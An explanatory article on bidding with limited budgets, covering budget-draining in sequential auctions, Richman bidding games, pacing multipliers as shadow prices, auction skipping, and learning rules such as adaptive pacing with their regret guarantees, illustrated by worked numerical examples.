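Che and Gale note that the second-price rule earns the seller more than the first-price rule in Pitchik and Schotter's two-item setting, the opposite of what Che and Gale find for one item. Under the second-price rule, the winner pays the losing bid, so a bidder can use up a rival's budget by losing narrowly. This gives both bidders a reason to bid aggressively in the first auction.

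### Do people drain each other?

Pitchik and Schotter (1988), in *Perfect Equilibria in Budget-Constrained Sequential Auctions*, tested the theory in a laboratory experiment in which bidders knew one another's budgets. They found that budgets changed how people bid. Prices were generally close to those of the trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which still makes sense if each player allows for a tiny chance that the other will bid by mistake.

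The refinement matters because these games often have several equilibria. In the two-firm example, the bids are in equilibrium whenever the richer firm bids between 20 and 25 and the poorer firm bids one more. The refinement leaves only the highest pair, 25 and 26. The poorer firm never gains by bidding less than 26, and a lower bid drains less of the richer firm's budget if that firm bids far too much by mistake. The predicted prices are 25 and 55.

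*Auction design and order of sale with budget-constrained bidders* (2023) reports a later experiment with three budget-limited bidders and two items. The seller earned more by offering the more valuable item first, as Benoît and Krishna had predicted. Kotowski mentions another experiment, by Kariv and colleagues, that supported Che and Gale's predictions for a single item that everyone values equally.

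These results are a little surprising given the earlier finding that most people overbid in a single second-price auction, since draining a rival's budget takes more foresight than bidding one's value. One possible reason is that mistakes cost more here. A firm that pays 50 for the first item gives up a large profit on the second, whereas someone who overbids by a dollar in a single auction usually loses nothing.

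### Bidding for the right to move

In the late 1980s, the mathematician David Richman proposed games in which two players bid for each move instead of taking turns. In *Richman Games*, Lazarus, Loeb and colleagues describe a game played with a token on a network of points. One player wants to move the token to a blue point, and the other wants to move it to a red one. Before each move both players write down a bid, and the higher bidder pays that amount to the opponent and moves the token. Money is worthless once the game ends.

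Each position has a critical share of the money. Blue can force a win if Blue holds more than that share, and Red can if Blue holds less. The critical share is 0 at the blue point and 1 at the red point, and everywhere else it is the average of the lowest and highest critical shares among the positions one move away.

Suppose Blue needs one more move to win and Red needs two. If Blue wins the next bid, the game is over and the critical share is 0. If Red wins it, each needs one move and the critical share is 1/2. The average is 1/4, so Blue wins with anything over a quarter of the money. Say Blue has 26 out of 100. Blue bids 25, the difference between the current critical share and the critical share after Blue wins a move. If Red bids more, Red must pay Blue more than 25, which leaves Blue with over 51 and able to win the last move. With only 24, Blue would lose, because Red could bid 25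 and still have 51 for the last move.

The critical share equals Red's chance of winning if a fair coin decided who moved each time and both played well. In this position Red would have to win two tosses, which has a probability of 1/4. Lazarus and colleagues also proved that a player with more than the critical share can win without knowing how much money the opponent has, whereas a bidder needs to know this to drain a rival's budget in a second-price auction.

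Richman's payment rule differs from Vickrey's in that the winner pays their own bid, not the loser's, and the money goes to the opponent instead of a seller. With the chips used in *Discrete bidding games* (2008), a player who bids twelve against ten pays the opponent twelve and makes the move. The amount of a losing bid has no effect on anyone's money, so a player can't drain a rival's budget by raising a losing bid. *Discrete All-Pay Bidding Games* (2015) notes that if your opponent bids 100, "it makes no difference whether your bid was 99 or 0". A player who keeps losing bids grows richer, because the winner's payments go to them.

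Where the winning bid goes also matters. *Bidding Mechanisms in Graph Games* (2019) compares Richman's rule with the "poorman" rule, under which the winner's bid goes to a bank. In infinite games that pay a long-run average, the starting budgets make no difference under Richman's rule, because money keeps passing back and forth between the players. Under the poorman rule, the game has the same value as one in which a biased coin decides who makes each move, with the bias set by the ratio of the starting budgets.

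## The best bid over many auctions with a limited budget

Advertisers who buy space on web pages meet different rivals in almost every auction, so each can treat the highest competing bid, p, as a price that their own bids do not affect. Gummadi, Key and Proutiere make this assumption for search advertising in *Repeated Auctions under Budget Constraints*. They also assume that budgets are much larger than any single price, typically by a factor of at least 100, and that the value and highest competing bid in each auction come from the same distributions, independently of the other auctions.

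An advertiser's value, v, still varies from one auction to the next. Platforms calculate it by multiplying what a click is worth to the advertiser by the predicted chance that this user will click (Afiouni and Kroer, 2026, *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*). If a click is worth $5, showing the advertisement is worth 10 cents when the chance is 2% and 25 cents when it is 5%. The advertiser usually gives the platform only a value per click, a budget and a target audience, and the platform's software does the bidding.

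Suppose an advertiser has a budget B of 11 and enters these five auctions in order.

| Auction | Value, v | Price, p | Gain, v − p | Gain per unit spent | Bid at 65% of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 | 6.50 (loses) |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2.00 | 5.85 (wins) |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 3.90 (wins) |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 5.20 (wins) |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 3.25 (loses) |

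If the advertiser bids its value, it wins the first auction for 9 and has 2 left, which is too little to win any of the others. Its total gain is 1. If it bids 65% of its value every time, it loses the first auction, wins the next three for 3, 3 and 5, and gains 12.

### Ranking auctions by value for money

The advertiser wants the largest total of v − p over the auctions it wins, while paying no more than B in total. *The Parity Ray Regularizer for Pacing in Auction Markets* (Celli, Kroer and colleagues, 2021) compares this to packing a knapsack. An advertiser who knew every price would start with the auction offering the most value per unit of money, v/p, and work down the list until the money ran out or v/p fell to 1, where a win costs as much as it is worth. In the example, it would buy in the second, third and fourth auctions, using up exactly 11.

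A real advertiser has to bid without knowing p. To see how it can still stop at the right place on the list, imagine that it pays an extra charge of μ for every unit it spends. Winning at price p then brings v − p − μp, which is positive exactly when

p < v/(1+μ).

The advertiser can apply this test without seeing p by bidding v/(1+μ), because it then wins exactly when p is below that amount. Economists call μ the shadow price of the budget, and the factor 1/(1+μ) is the pacing multiplier, α. The advertiser should choose μ so that its payments just use up the budget. If it could bid its full value in every auction and still have money left, μ is 0 and α is 1.

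No other way of spending the budget does better than the scaled bids. Any affordable set of wins costs at most B, so the imaginary charge on it is at most μB, and its gain is at most μB plus what remains of the gain after the charge. That remainder is largest if the advertiser wins exactly the auctions in which v − (1+μ)p is positive, as the scaled bids do. With μ = 0.5, the charge leaves 4.5, 1.5 and 0.5 in the second, third and fourth auctions and makes the other two unprofitable. These amounts add up to 6.5, and μB is 5.5, so no plan can gain more than 12.

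The shadow price also measures the value of a little more money. With one more unit, the advertiser could buy a quarter of the fifth item, if the item were divisible, and gain 0.25. With one unit less, it would have to give up a fifth of the fourth item and lose 0.60. Any μ between these figures gives the same three wins, so multipliers from just above 0.625 to just below 0.8 all work. With thousands of auctions, the range usually narrows to almost a single number.

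### What the money could have bought later

Gummadi and colleagues reach the same formula from the position of a bidder who meets the auctions one at a time. Let B now be the money left, and let V(B) be the most the bidder can expect to gain from all later auctions with that balance. As before, δ is the worth today of a gain of 1 in the next round, and here it is just under 1. Winning at price p brings v − p + δV(B − p), and losing brings δV(B). The bidder should therefore want to win when

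p + δ[V(B) − V(B − p)] < v.

The left side is the true cost of winning, which is the price plus the future gain the bidder gives up by spending that money now. This cost rises with p, so it equals v at only one price. The bidder should bid that price, or the whole balance if the balance is smaller. The proof is the same as for a single auction, with the true cost in place of the price.

If p is small compared with B, spending it lowers future gains by about p × V′(B), where V′(B) is the slope of V at B, meaning the extra future gain from one more unit of money. With δ very close to 1, the true cost is p(1 + V′(B)), and the best bid is

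b = v/(1 + V′(B)).

This is the earlier formula with V′(B) as the shadow price. Gummadi and colleagues prove it in the limit where discounting between consecutive auctions becomes negligible and budgets grow in proportion.

They also show how to calculate V. When the bidder has no income, (1 − δ)V(B) equals the average of v − (1 + V′(B))p over all auctions, counting negative amounts as zero. Suppose an advertiser values every win at 10, faces competing bids that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and gives each auction 1% less weight than the one before. With a balance of about 405, it should bid 8 and can expect future gains worth 400. With a balance of about 97, it should bid 5 and can expect 250. Its bids fall as its money runs down because each remaining unit of money becomes more valuable.

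### Why one multiplier is enough

In a second-price auction, a bidder's own bid does not set the price they pay, so a bidder with a budget is in effect choosing from a list of items at fixed prices. The best choice is to buy every item whose ratio of value to price (v/p) is above some cutoff, which the bidder can do by bidding a constant fraction of value on every item. Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues (2017), in *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets*, prove that whatever the rivals bid, some constant fraction is at least as good as any other set of bids, provided the bidder can choose what share to take of any item where they tie.

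The proof moves money from one auction to another. Suppose the advertiser bids 82% of its value in the fifth auction and wins for 4, but bids only 61% in the fourth and loses. If it could buy four-fifths of the fourth item, moving the 4 units there would give up a gain of 1 for a gain of 0.60 per unit, or 2.40 in total. A bidder can improve its result in this way whenever it bids different fractions of its value in different auctions and this changes what it wins.

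The argument does not hold under first-price rules, where the winner pays its own bid. If the five auctions were first-price and the advertiser could see the competing bids, it would bid slightly more than 3, 3 and 5 in the second, third and fourth auctions. These bids are about 33%, 50% and 63% of its values, and it would gain almost 12. If it had to use one multiplier for all five auctions, its best choice would be to bid just over half its value in each. It would then win the second auction for about 4.50 and the third for about 3, and gain almost 7.50.

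In a first-price auction, an advertiser who cannot see the competing bids should still divide its value by 1+μ, but it then has to bid below the result. Suppose competing bids are equally likely to fall anywhere between 3 and 10, and μ is 0.25. A value of 10 becomes 8, and the best bid is halfway between 3 and 8, or 5.50. A value of 5 becomes 4, and the best bid is 3.50. The first bid is 55% of value and the second is 70%, so no single multiplier gives both bids.

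*The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (Chen, Kroer and Kumar, 2024) notes that when all bidders scale their bids under first-price rules, they are no longer making best responses to one another. Researchers still study scaled first-price bids, partly because they can prove guarantees about the resulting welfare, according to *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026).

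Gummadi and colleagues find that in search engine auctions for several positions at once, a patient bidder without a deadline should again replace v with v/(1 + V′(B)) and then bid whatever would be best for that smaller value in a single auction of the same type.

### Skipping auctions and running out of money

The advertiser has a budget of 200 for 100 auctions. Each win is worth 10, and competing bids are again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. If the advertiser bids 10 until the money is gone, it wins about the first 40 auctions at an average price of 5. If it enters 40% of the auctions at random and bids 10 in those, it also wins about 40 at an average price of 5. Its gain is about 200 either way.

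If the advertiser enters every auction with a lower bid b, it wins b/10 of them at an average price of b/2, so it spends b²/20 per auction. Setting this equal to the target spend of 2 gives a bid of 6.32. The advertiser then wins about 63 auctions at an average price of 3.16 and gains about 432, more than twice as much from the same budget. Its multiplier is 0.632, and the shadow price is 0.58.

Conitzer and colleagues make the same comparison for a bidder who has a budget of $10 and values each win at $5. Bidding $5 wins the first six auctions and gains $20, while bidding $2 wins seven and gains $25. They point out that skipping auctions at random keeps an advertiser in the market all day, so competition doesn't fall as budgets run out. But the advertiser may skip the cheapest auctions.

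Instead of skipping auctions at random, an advertiser can look at its own value before deciding whether to enter, and bid exactly that value if it enters. *Dynamic Budget Throttling in Repeated Second-Price Auctions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies this approach. The advertiser can avoid auctions where its value is low, but not those where p turns out to be high. If values and competing bids come from fixed distributions and truthful bidding would overspend, even the best strategy of this kind generally gains less than scaling, by an amount that grows in proportion to T. The gap grows no faster than about the square root of T if p is the same in every auction, because the advertiser can then identify the bargains from its value alone. The same is true if the budget is large enough for truthful bidding throughout.

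Scaling also copes better with competing bids that follow no pattern. Over a long series, it still guarantees a share of the best possible gain equal to B/T divided by the highest possible value, which is a fifth for this advertiser. No skipping strategy can guarantee any share, even if the advertiser's value never changes. When only the values are erratic and competing bids come from a fixed distribution, skipping can give the same guarantee as scaling.

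Facebook, Google, LinkedIn and Yahoo! have nevertheless all used skipping. One reason is that some advertisers do not allow a platform to change their bids. Another is that skipping gives an advertiser better information about unfamiliar parts of the market. If it has only a small budget for a new audience, heavily scaled bids may never win, and it learns nothing about that audience. If it instead enters a few auctions with full bids, it wins some of them at a small cost.

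### Budgets that are worthless afterwards

The formula v/(1+μ) assumes that the bidder keeps unspent money and values it. Some bidders can't, such as food banks that bid for donated food with an artificial currency, or students at universities that allocate course seats the same way. These bidders want the largest total value from their tokens and place no value on leftovers. The price therefore matters only through the charge μ on each token spent, and winning at price p brings v − μp. This is positive when p is below v/μ, so the bidder should bid v/μ.

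The two formulas often lead to the same bids. With 11 tokens in the five auctions, the best purchases are still the second, third and fourth, because the ranking by v/p has not changed. The bidder can again bid 65% of value, which now corresponds to a μ of 1.54 instead of 0.54. The bids differ only when the budget is more than truthful bidding would spend. Suppose there is a sixth auction with a value of 4 and a price of 5, and both budgets are 29. The bidder who keeps the change bids truthfully, wins the first five auctions for 24 and keeps the remaining 5. The token holder bids 1.3 times its value and wins all six for 29, for a total value of 42 instead of 38.

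Bidding 1.3 times one's value can make sense when the budget is in tokens, because a token has no value of its own. In effect, 1/μ is an exchange rate that depends on how many tokens the bidder has and what they can buy. Berriaud, Elokda and colleagues (2024) observe in *To Spend or to Gain* that token holders therefore have to learn what their currency is worth as well as how to spend it. If a bidder's estimate of μ falls close to zero, the bid v/μ becomes very large, and a few such bids can use up the bidder's tokens. Berriaud and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum for μ.

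Their main case is a currency that bidders can earn back. Commuters bid each day for a limited number of places on an uncongested road, and the winners pay the highest losing bid in a currency called karma. The system shares the payments equally among all the commuters. With ten commuters and one place, the highest loser sets the price and receives a tenth of it. If that commuter raises a losing bid from 20 to 30 and still loses, they collect one more unit of karma. Truthful bidding is therefore not a dominant strategy in this auction, even though it follows a second-price rule.

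Real money can be worthless to the bidder too, for example when a marketing department must return any money left at the end of the year. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) gives the example of a $1,000 campaign on LinkedIn that aims for as many clicks as possible. If the budget is large enough, software that pursues only this goal will buy clicks for more than they are worth to the company. An advertiser can prevent this by limiting the cost per click, for example to $2.

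### Deadlines and refills

An advertiser with a fixed period and no preference for early gains should bid the same fraction of its value throughout, unlike the impatient advertiser with no deadline, which lowered its bids as its balance fell. Gummadi and colleagues show that with many auctions ahead, the best rule does not depend on the time or the remaining balance. If the advertiser with 200 for 100 auctions bids 6.32 each time, it expects to have 100 left after 50 auctions, which is still 2 per auction.

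In a real campaign, the balance will differ from this path by chance, and the advertiser can recalculate its bid. If it has 60 left for the last 20 auctions, it can spend 3 on each on average, and the best bid rises to 7.75. If it has only 20 left, the best bid falls to 4.47. In the hundredth and final auction, leftover money has no other use, so the shadow price is zero and the advertiser should bid 10, or its whole balance if that is less.

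Many advertisers have a budget that refills. Gummadi and colleagues model this by adding a fixed income to the balance in every period. The bidder still bids less as the balance falls, but only down to the level at which average spending equals income. With an income of 2 per auction and almost nothing saved, the advertiser in the example should bid 6.32, the same as if it had 200 for 100 auctions. With savings, it should bid more. Without income, its bids would fall towards zero as the money ran out.

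Gummadi and colleagues also consider budgets that reset to a fixed amount at regular intervals, as a daily advertising budget does. Each day is then a separate problem with its own deadline and shadow price. An advertiser whose budget resets to 200 every day has no reason to save money for better auctions the next day.

### Changing prices, large items and rivals who react

In hindsight, a single multiplier is the best choice even when prices change, because the proof works for any list of values and prices. It is hard to find that multiplier before seeing the list, so software has to estimate it from spending as the auctions go by.

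Predictable changes in competing bids cause little trouble. Suppose these bids range from 0 to 10 in 50 daytime auctions and from 0 to 5 in 50 at night. With a budget of 200 and a value of 10, a constant bid of 5.48 wins every night auction and about 27 of the daytime ones, for a gain of about 574. Afiouni and Kroer describe platforms as setting a spending plan and adjusting the multiplier to follow it. A plan that spent 100 by day and 100 at night would need bids of 6.32 by day and 4.47 at night, and would gain about 563. Splitting the budget evenly is therefore a reasonable approximation here, though not the best policy.

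When prices change unpredictably, any bidder can fall short of the best possible result. Suppose the price is 5 in the first 50 auctions and will be either 4 or 12 in the other 50. If the advertiser spends its budget of 200 early, it gains 200. If it saves everything, it gains 300 when the price falls to 4 and nothing when it rises to 12. Whatever share it spends early, it ends up at least about 67 short of the best possible result in one of the two cases. With ten times as many auctions and ten times the budget, the shortfall is ten times as large. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (2026) calls this the spend-or-save dilemma and explains that it rules out matching the best fixed multiplier when conditions can change arbitrarily.

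Scaling every bid by the same multiplier can also work poorly when items are large relative to the budget. In an example adapted from Conitzer and colleagues, a bidder with a budget of 4 values two items at 8 and 4, and the rival bids are 4 and 1. To win the first item with scaled bids, the bidder must bid at least half of value, but this also wins the second item and brings the total payment to 5. The bidder therefore has to use a lower multiplier and win only the second item, for a gain of 3. Bidding 8 for the first item and nothing for the second would gain 4. According to *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (2026), the loss from scaling is never more than about the value of one item. That is a lot for a bidder who wins only a few items, but almost nothing for an advertiser who wins thousands of auctions.

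The slope formula also becomes inaccurate when one purchase uses up much of the balance. An advertiser with 6 left and two auctions to go would get a bid of 7.14 from the slope formula, which is more than it has. The exact calculation, which uses the full difference V(B) − V(B − p), gives 5.90.

The advertiser also needs to know v. *RTB Formulation Using Point Process* (2023) shows that the simple formula can fail if the bidder has only partial information about the user and the competing bid is related to the user's true value. If rivals with better data bid high for the users most likely to buy, an advertiser wins mostly users the rivals did not want. Its bid should then account for what winning at a given price implies about the user, as an oil company's bid does when it corrects for the winner's curse.

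Another assumption is that the gains from separate wins add up. Celli and colleagues note that some advertisers care about the mix of people they reach. Someone running a survey may want an even sample, and a dating app may need users from both sides of its market. The value of one more win then depends on who has already seen the advertisement, so a multiplier based on the budget alone is not enough.

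Finally, a rival who reacts can exploit scaled bids. In the second of the five auctions, the advertiser bids 5.85 and pays 3. A rival who knew the advertiser's multiplier could drain its budget by bidding 5.80 there. The advertiser would still win, but it would pay 5.80 and have only 2.20 left after the third auction, so it could not buy the fourth item.

Celli and colleagues consider fixed price distributions reasonable in large markets, where one bidder has almost no influence, but not in small ones, where bidders respond to one another's spending. Gummadi and colleagues justify the assumption with a model in which a few bidders, picked at random from a very large population, compete in each auction. Even in that model, rivals also scale their bids to fit their budgets, so the prices one advertiser takes as given depend on everyone else's multipliers.

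## Learning how far to shade while bidding

The advertiser with a budget of 200 for 100 auctions should bid 6.32, but it can calculate this only if it knows that competing bids are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. A new advertiser doesn't know this. It sees its value, v, just before each bid, doesn't know what later auctions will offer, and may learn only whether it won each auction and what it paid. It therefore has to find the right shadow price, μ, while spending its budget.

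### Regret

An advertiser can gain a lot without bidding well if it has a large budget or a lucky run of cheap auctions. Simmons (2019), in *Where the Bidding Never Stops*, reports that Santiago Balseiro of Columbia and Yonatan Gur of Stanford instead compared an advertiser's results with the best that someone could have done on the same budget, knowing every value and every competing bid in advance.

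Regret is how much more a benchmark like this would have earned than a learning bidder did. In the earlier example of five auctions and a budget of 11, the best affordable set of wins gained 12 and truthful bidding gained 1, so the truthful bidder's regret was 11.

Another common benchmark is the best fixed multiplier in hindsight, the single factor that would have earned the bidder the most if applied to every value. The two benchmarks are almost the same in second-price auctions but can differ greatly in first-price auctions.

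How regret grows with the number of auctions, T, matters most. If it grows in proportion to T, the bidder never gets better, but if it grows in proportion to √T, the average regret per auction shrinks towards zero. For example, a regret of 50 after 100 auctions (0.50 per auction) would then grow to about 500 after 10,000 auctions (0.05 per auction).

### Adaptive pacing

Balseiro and Gur (2019), in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, proposed a rule called adaptive pacing. The bidder keeps a current guess at μ and does three things in every auction:

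1. Bid v/(1+μ), or the remaining balance if that is smaller.
2. Observe the spend, which is the price after a win and zero after a loss.
3. Raise μ if the spend was above the target, B/T, and lower it if the spend was below.

The size of the change is the difference between the spend and the target, multiplied by a small fixed step:

new μ = μ + step × (spend − B/T).

If this is below zero, the bidder sets μ to 0, so it never bids more than its value. The table shows three auctions with a target of 2, a step of 0.1 and a starting μ of 0.5.

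| Value, v | Highest competing bid, p | μ before | Bid | Spend | μ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 5.50 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.7 |

The win at a price of 5 exceeded the target by 3, so μ rose by 0.3. The same value of 9 then produced a lower bid, which lost, and μ fell by 0.2. A loss lowers μ and raises the next bid, and so does a win at a price below 2. Simmons's summary of the rule, to lower the next bid after a win and raise it after a loss, is nearly right but omits this second case.

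The rule works because it lowers a ceiling on the bidder's possible gain. For any μ, no plan can gain more than μB plus the total profit from auctions that are still profitable after an imaginary charge of μ on every unit spent. The right μ minimizes this ceiling. Each auction adds μ × B/T to the ceiling, plus v − (1+μ)p if the bidder wins. The first auction in the table adds 2μ + 9 − 5(1+μ) = 4 − 3μ, so raising μ lowers the ceiling at a rate of 3. An auction the bidder loses adds only 2μ, so lowering μ lowers the ceiling at a rate of 2. The spend minus the target therefore shows which way to move μ and how fast the ceiling falls. The bidder takes a small step in that direction, a method called gradient descent.

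The rule also limits how early the money can run out. In the three auctions the bidder spent 8 against a target of 6, and this excess of 2 equals the total rise in μ divided by the step. Overspending can therefore continue only while μ rises. If no value exceeds 10, μ can't go above 4 in this example, because the highest possible bid is then 2, which is the target. The bidder can therefore never be more than 40 ahead of schedule, and the money lasts at least until the 75th of 100 auctions. With 10,000 auctions and a step of 0.01, it runs out at most 205 auctions early. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) restate the general bound, which holds whatever rivals bid, in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*.

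A smaller step makes μ fluctuate less, but the bidder then takes longer to recover from a bad starting guess. Suppose every win is worth 10 and competing bids are again equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, so the right μ is 0.58. At μ = 0.5 the advertiser spends 2.22 per auction on average, which raises μ by an average of only 0.02, while a single auction can lower it by 0.2 or raise it by more than 0.4. A step of about 1/√T balances these fluctuations against slow recovery, which gives 0.1 for 100 auctions and 0.01 for 10,000.

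### When the market is stable

Balseiro and Gur proved that regret grows no faster than √T if values and rivals' bids come from the same distributions in every auction, independently of earlier auctions. Their proof needed some technical conditions on those distributions, which Balseiro and other co-authors later removed. The bidder needs no data on competitors, but it must know roughly how many auctions there will be to set its target spending per auction.

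Part of this regret is bad luck that no bidder could avoid. Researchers usually compare the bidder with a policy that has to keep to its budget only on average, while the bidder must never exceed it. Chen and colleagues, in their work on skipping auctions, use a case like this one to show how much the stricter limit reduces the gain. Every win is worth 3, the competing bid is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the budget is 1.50 per auction. Over 100 auctions, the budget is exactly enough to win everything on average, for a gain of 150. If 60 of the prices are low, the bidder wins everything, gains 160 and has 10 left over. If only 40 are low, it can't afford five of the high-priced auctions and gains 135. Gains fall further below 150 when prices are high than they rise above it when prices are low, so the average gain is about 1 below 150. Over 10,000 auctions the average shortfall is about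 10, even for a bidder who knows every price in advance.

### When the market can do anything

If values and competing bids follow no pattern, adaptive pacing still guarantees a share of the best possible gain. As mentioned earlier, this share is B/T divided by the highest possible value. For an advertiser with a target spend of 2 per round and values up to 10, it is one fifth.

No method can guarantee more. The proof uses a series of auctions in which either spending or saving can turn out to be a mistake. Suppose the price is always just under 10, so a budget of 200 buys 20 wins. The 100 auctions come in five blocks of 20. Each win in the first block gains a tiny amount, g, and the gain per win can rise tenfold with each block, up to 10,000g in the fifth. But after each block there is only a one-in-ten chance that the gains keep rising. Otherwise every later item is worth exactly its price,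 so winning it gains nothing.

A bidder gains g from each win in the first block. Waiting for the second block gives a one-in-ten chance of gaining 10g per win, which also averages g. The same is true of every later block, so the learner gains 20g on average however it spends the budget. A bidder with full knowledge would spend the whole budget in the last good block and gain 92g on average, so the learner gets 22% of what that bidder gets. If the gains rise more steeply and the chances of continuing shrink to match, the share falls towards a fifth.

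This argument doesn't depend on how the bidder chooses its bids, so it applies to every strategy. It also shows that the worst case is artificial, because a sensible bidder is held to a fifth of the best result only if the market offers the right temptations at the right moments. The guarantee is a lower bound and gives little indication of what an advertiser should expect on an ordinary day.

### Other auctions and a gentler benchmark

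Platforms use similar pacing rules outside second-price auctions. A December 2025 revision by Gaitonde and colleagues covers every auction format that meets two conditions. A bidder never pays more than their bid, and a bidder who raises their bid to get more advertising pays at least the old bid for each extra unit. First-price auctions, second-price auctions and search engines' auctions for several positions all qualify.

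In a stable market, regret then grows no faster than T^(3/4), measured against the multiplier that would spend exactly the target on average. A regret of 50 after 100 auctions could grow to about 1,600 after 10,000. This bound is weaker than √T, and Gaitonde and colleagues accept that it may not be the best possible. It holds whether the advertiser wants to maximize gain or total value. In first-price auctions, though, the benchmark is itself a scaled bid, and an advertiser pursuing gain could do better by shading in other ways.

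The proof also assumes that average spending changes smoothly with μ. If every win were worth 10 and every competing bid were 5, the advertiser would win every auction with μ just under 1 and none with μ just over 1, so no value of μ would make it spend an average of 2 per auction. A little randomness in rivals' bids is enough to prevent this jump.

For changing markets, Gaitonde and colleagues compare the bidder with a sequence of multipliers, each of which would spend the target on average in its own auction. In the earlier example with expensive days and cheap nights, this sequence splits the budget evenly and gains slightly less than the best constant bid. A bidder can get close to this benchmark even if rivals change their bids in response to its own, provided that the right multiplier doesn't move around too much over the whole series. But the benchmark ignores the choice between spending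 now and saving for later, so a bidder can match it and still miss a run of bargains at the end. It also takes rivals' bids as they were, so it doesn't count what the bidder lost by provoking them.

The same researchers ran adaptive pacing on data from Microsoft's Bing, using about 2.4 million auctions from one week in April 2022. Every campaign that entered at least 1,000 auctions used the rule at the same time, so they were all learning against one another. Nobody has proved that regret per auction vanishes for all bidders in this situation, but it did in the simulations. Regret against the best fixed multiplier grew roughly as T^0.58 under second-price rules, or slightly more slowly when the aim was total value, and as T^0.54 under first-price rules. These results probably overstate the rule's performance somewhat, because the researchers tuned the step sizes by trial on the same data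 and started each campaign from a multiplier suited to its budget. An older method that raises or lowers the multiplier by a fixed percentage did clearly worse, even though they tuned it too.

An advertiser who buys on several platforms has to learn one μ for all of them and a separate way of bidding on each. In *Multi-Platform Budget Management in Ad Markets with Non-IC Auctions*, Susan, Golrezaei and Schrijvers (2023) divide every value by 1+μ and then choose the best bid for that smaller value under each platform's rules. On first-price platforms, the best bid depends on how rivals bid, so the advertiser learns this too. Their regret bound is also T^(3/4), but it assumes that the advertiser sees all the other bids after every round, which is far more information than adaptive pacing needs.

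*Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions* (2026) instead gives a rule that adjusts the bid itself using only the target and the last payment. It proves that, for bidders who want as many wins as possible, the rule is robust to arbitrary bidding by rivals in both first-price and second-price auctions. Such bidders value every item equally, so they don't need to save money for a more valuable item, though a cheaper one may still come later.

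### Learning when to skip

An advertiser that skips auctions instead of scaling its bids can learn in a similar way. But it bids its full value whenever it enters, so it also has to estimate beforehand how much it is likely to pay.

The method of Chen and colleagues records the competing bids observed so far. Suppose these are 3, 6 and 9, and the next item is worth 8 to the advertiser. Entering against those bids would have gained the advertiser 5, 2 and 0, or 2.33 on average, and cost 3, 6 and 0, or 3 on average. The advertiser uses these averages as estimates and enters if the gain is at least λ times the cost, where λ has the same role as μ and rises or falls with spending in the same way.

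Because three sightings are weak evidence, the method raises its estimate of the gain and lowers its estimate of the cost by a margin that shrinks as the list grows. At first the margins are so large that the advertiser enters every auction. With 10,000 auctions and competing bids spread evenly from 0 to 10, the advertiser needs about 240 sightings before the estimated cost of entering with a value of 8 rises above zero.

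Regret grows no faster than √(T log T), which is almost as good as the bound for adaptive pacing. The advertiser must see the competing bid in each auction it enters, but not in those it skips. This is enough to learn from because the method never skips auctions for long. Chen and colleagues prove that an advertiser with a target of 2 and values up to 10 enters at least 2% of auctions. Learning is slower with a smaller budget.

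The two regret figures use different benchmarks, however. The skipper's regret measures how much less it gains than the best way of skipping, so a skipper could have zero regret and still gain less than it would by scaling. For the advertiser with 200 to spend over 100 auctions, skipping gained less than half as much as scaling.

### Learning what a win is worth

So far we have assumed that the advertiser knows v before bidding. A company with a new product may have no idea what a click is worth, because it doesn't know how many visitors will buy. It can only find out by paying for clicks.

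Suppose every win is worth the same to a bidder, either 10 or nothing with equal probability, and a single win reveals which. The highest competing bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. In the last auction, the bidder can't use what it learns, so it should bid the expected value, 5, and gains 1.25 on average. If it already knew the value, it would bid 10 or 0 accordingly and gain 2.50 on average. Winning the second-to-last auction is therefore worth an extra 1.25 for the information, and the best bid there is 6.25.

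This is the earlier formula v − (L − W), where W and L are the later gains after winning and after losing. A bidder who wants only one piano gains nothing from later auctions after winning, so W is smaller than L and the bidder shades. Here the bidder learns something by winning, so W is larger than L and the best bid is above the estimate. With three auctions left, the best bid is 6.80. With many left, it levels off at about 7.07, because the bidder may soon be able to get the same information at a low price.

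Iyer, Johari and Sundararajan (2014) proved in *Mean Field Equilibria of Dynamic Auctions with Learning* that, in large markets where each bidder treats the distribution of rivals' bids as fixed, the best bid is the current expected value plus the expected benefit of one more observation.

One win usually reveals much less. Suppose each win brings in 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, so a win is worth 5 on average, and the competing bid is always 3. The bidder makes sure to win the first auction, then always bids the average of what its past wins brought in. If the first win brings in nothing, the bidder bids zero from then on. It never wins again, so it never corrects its estimate, and it misses an average gain of 2 in each later auction. If the first win brings in 10, the bidder bids too much at first, but it keeps winning for a while, and the new results usually bring its average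 close to 5.

This is why Weed, Perchet and Rigollet (2016), in *Online Learning in Repeated Auctions*, have the bidder add a margin to its average that shrinks as wins accumulate. Under the second-price rule, this margin costs little. Suppose the highest competing bid is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Bidding m above the item's value loses money only when the highest competing bid falls between the two, and the average loss is then m/2, so the expected cost is m²/20. If the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n wins, the cost shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the total grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of auctions, T. They showed that regret can grow logarithmically when, roughly, rivals' bids don't cluster around the true value. Even if the item's value changes arbitrarily from one auction to the next, regret against the best fixed bid can grow more slowly than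 T.

A limited budget, by contrast, lowers the best bid, because money spent on learning isn't available later. With a shadow price of μ, the bidder should add the value of the information to its estimate and divide the total by 1+μ. For the bidder with two auctions left and a μ of 0.25, the charge on later spending reduces the value of the information from 1.25 to 1, so the best bid is (5 + 1)/1.25, or 4.80. The value of information alone would have raised the bid from 5 to 6.25, and the budget alone would have lowered it to 4. In this example, the best bid is below the estimate of 5 whenever μ is above about 0.21.

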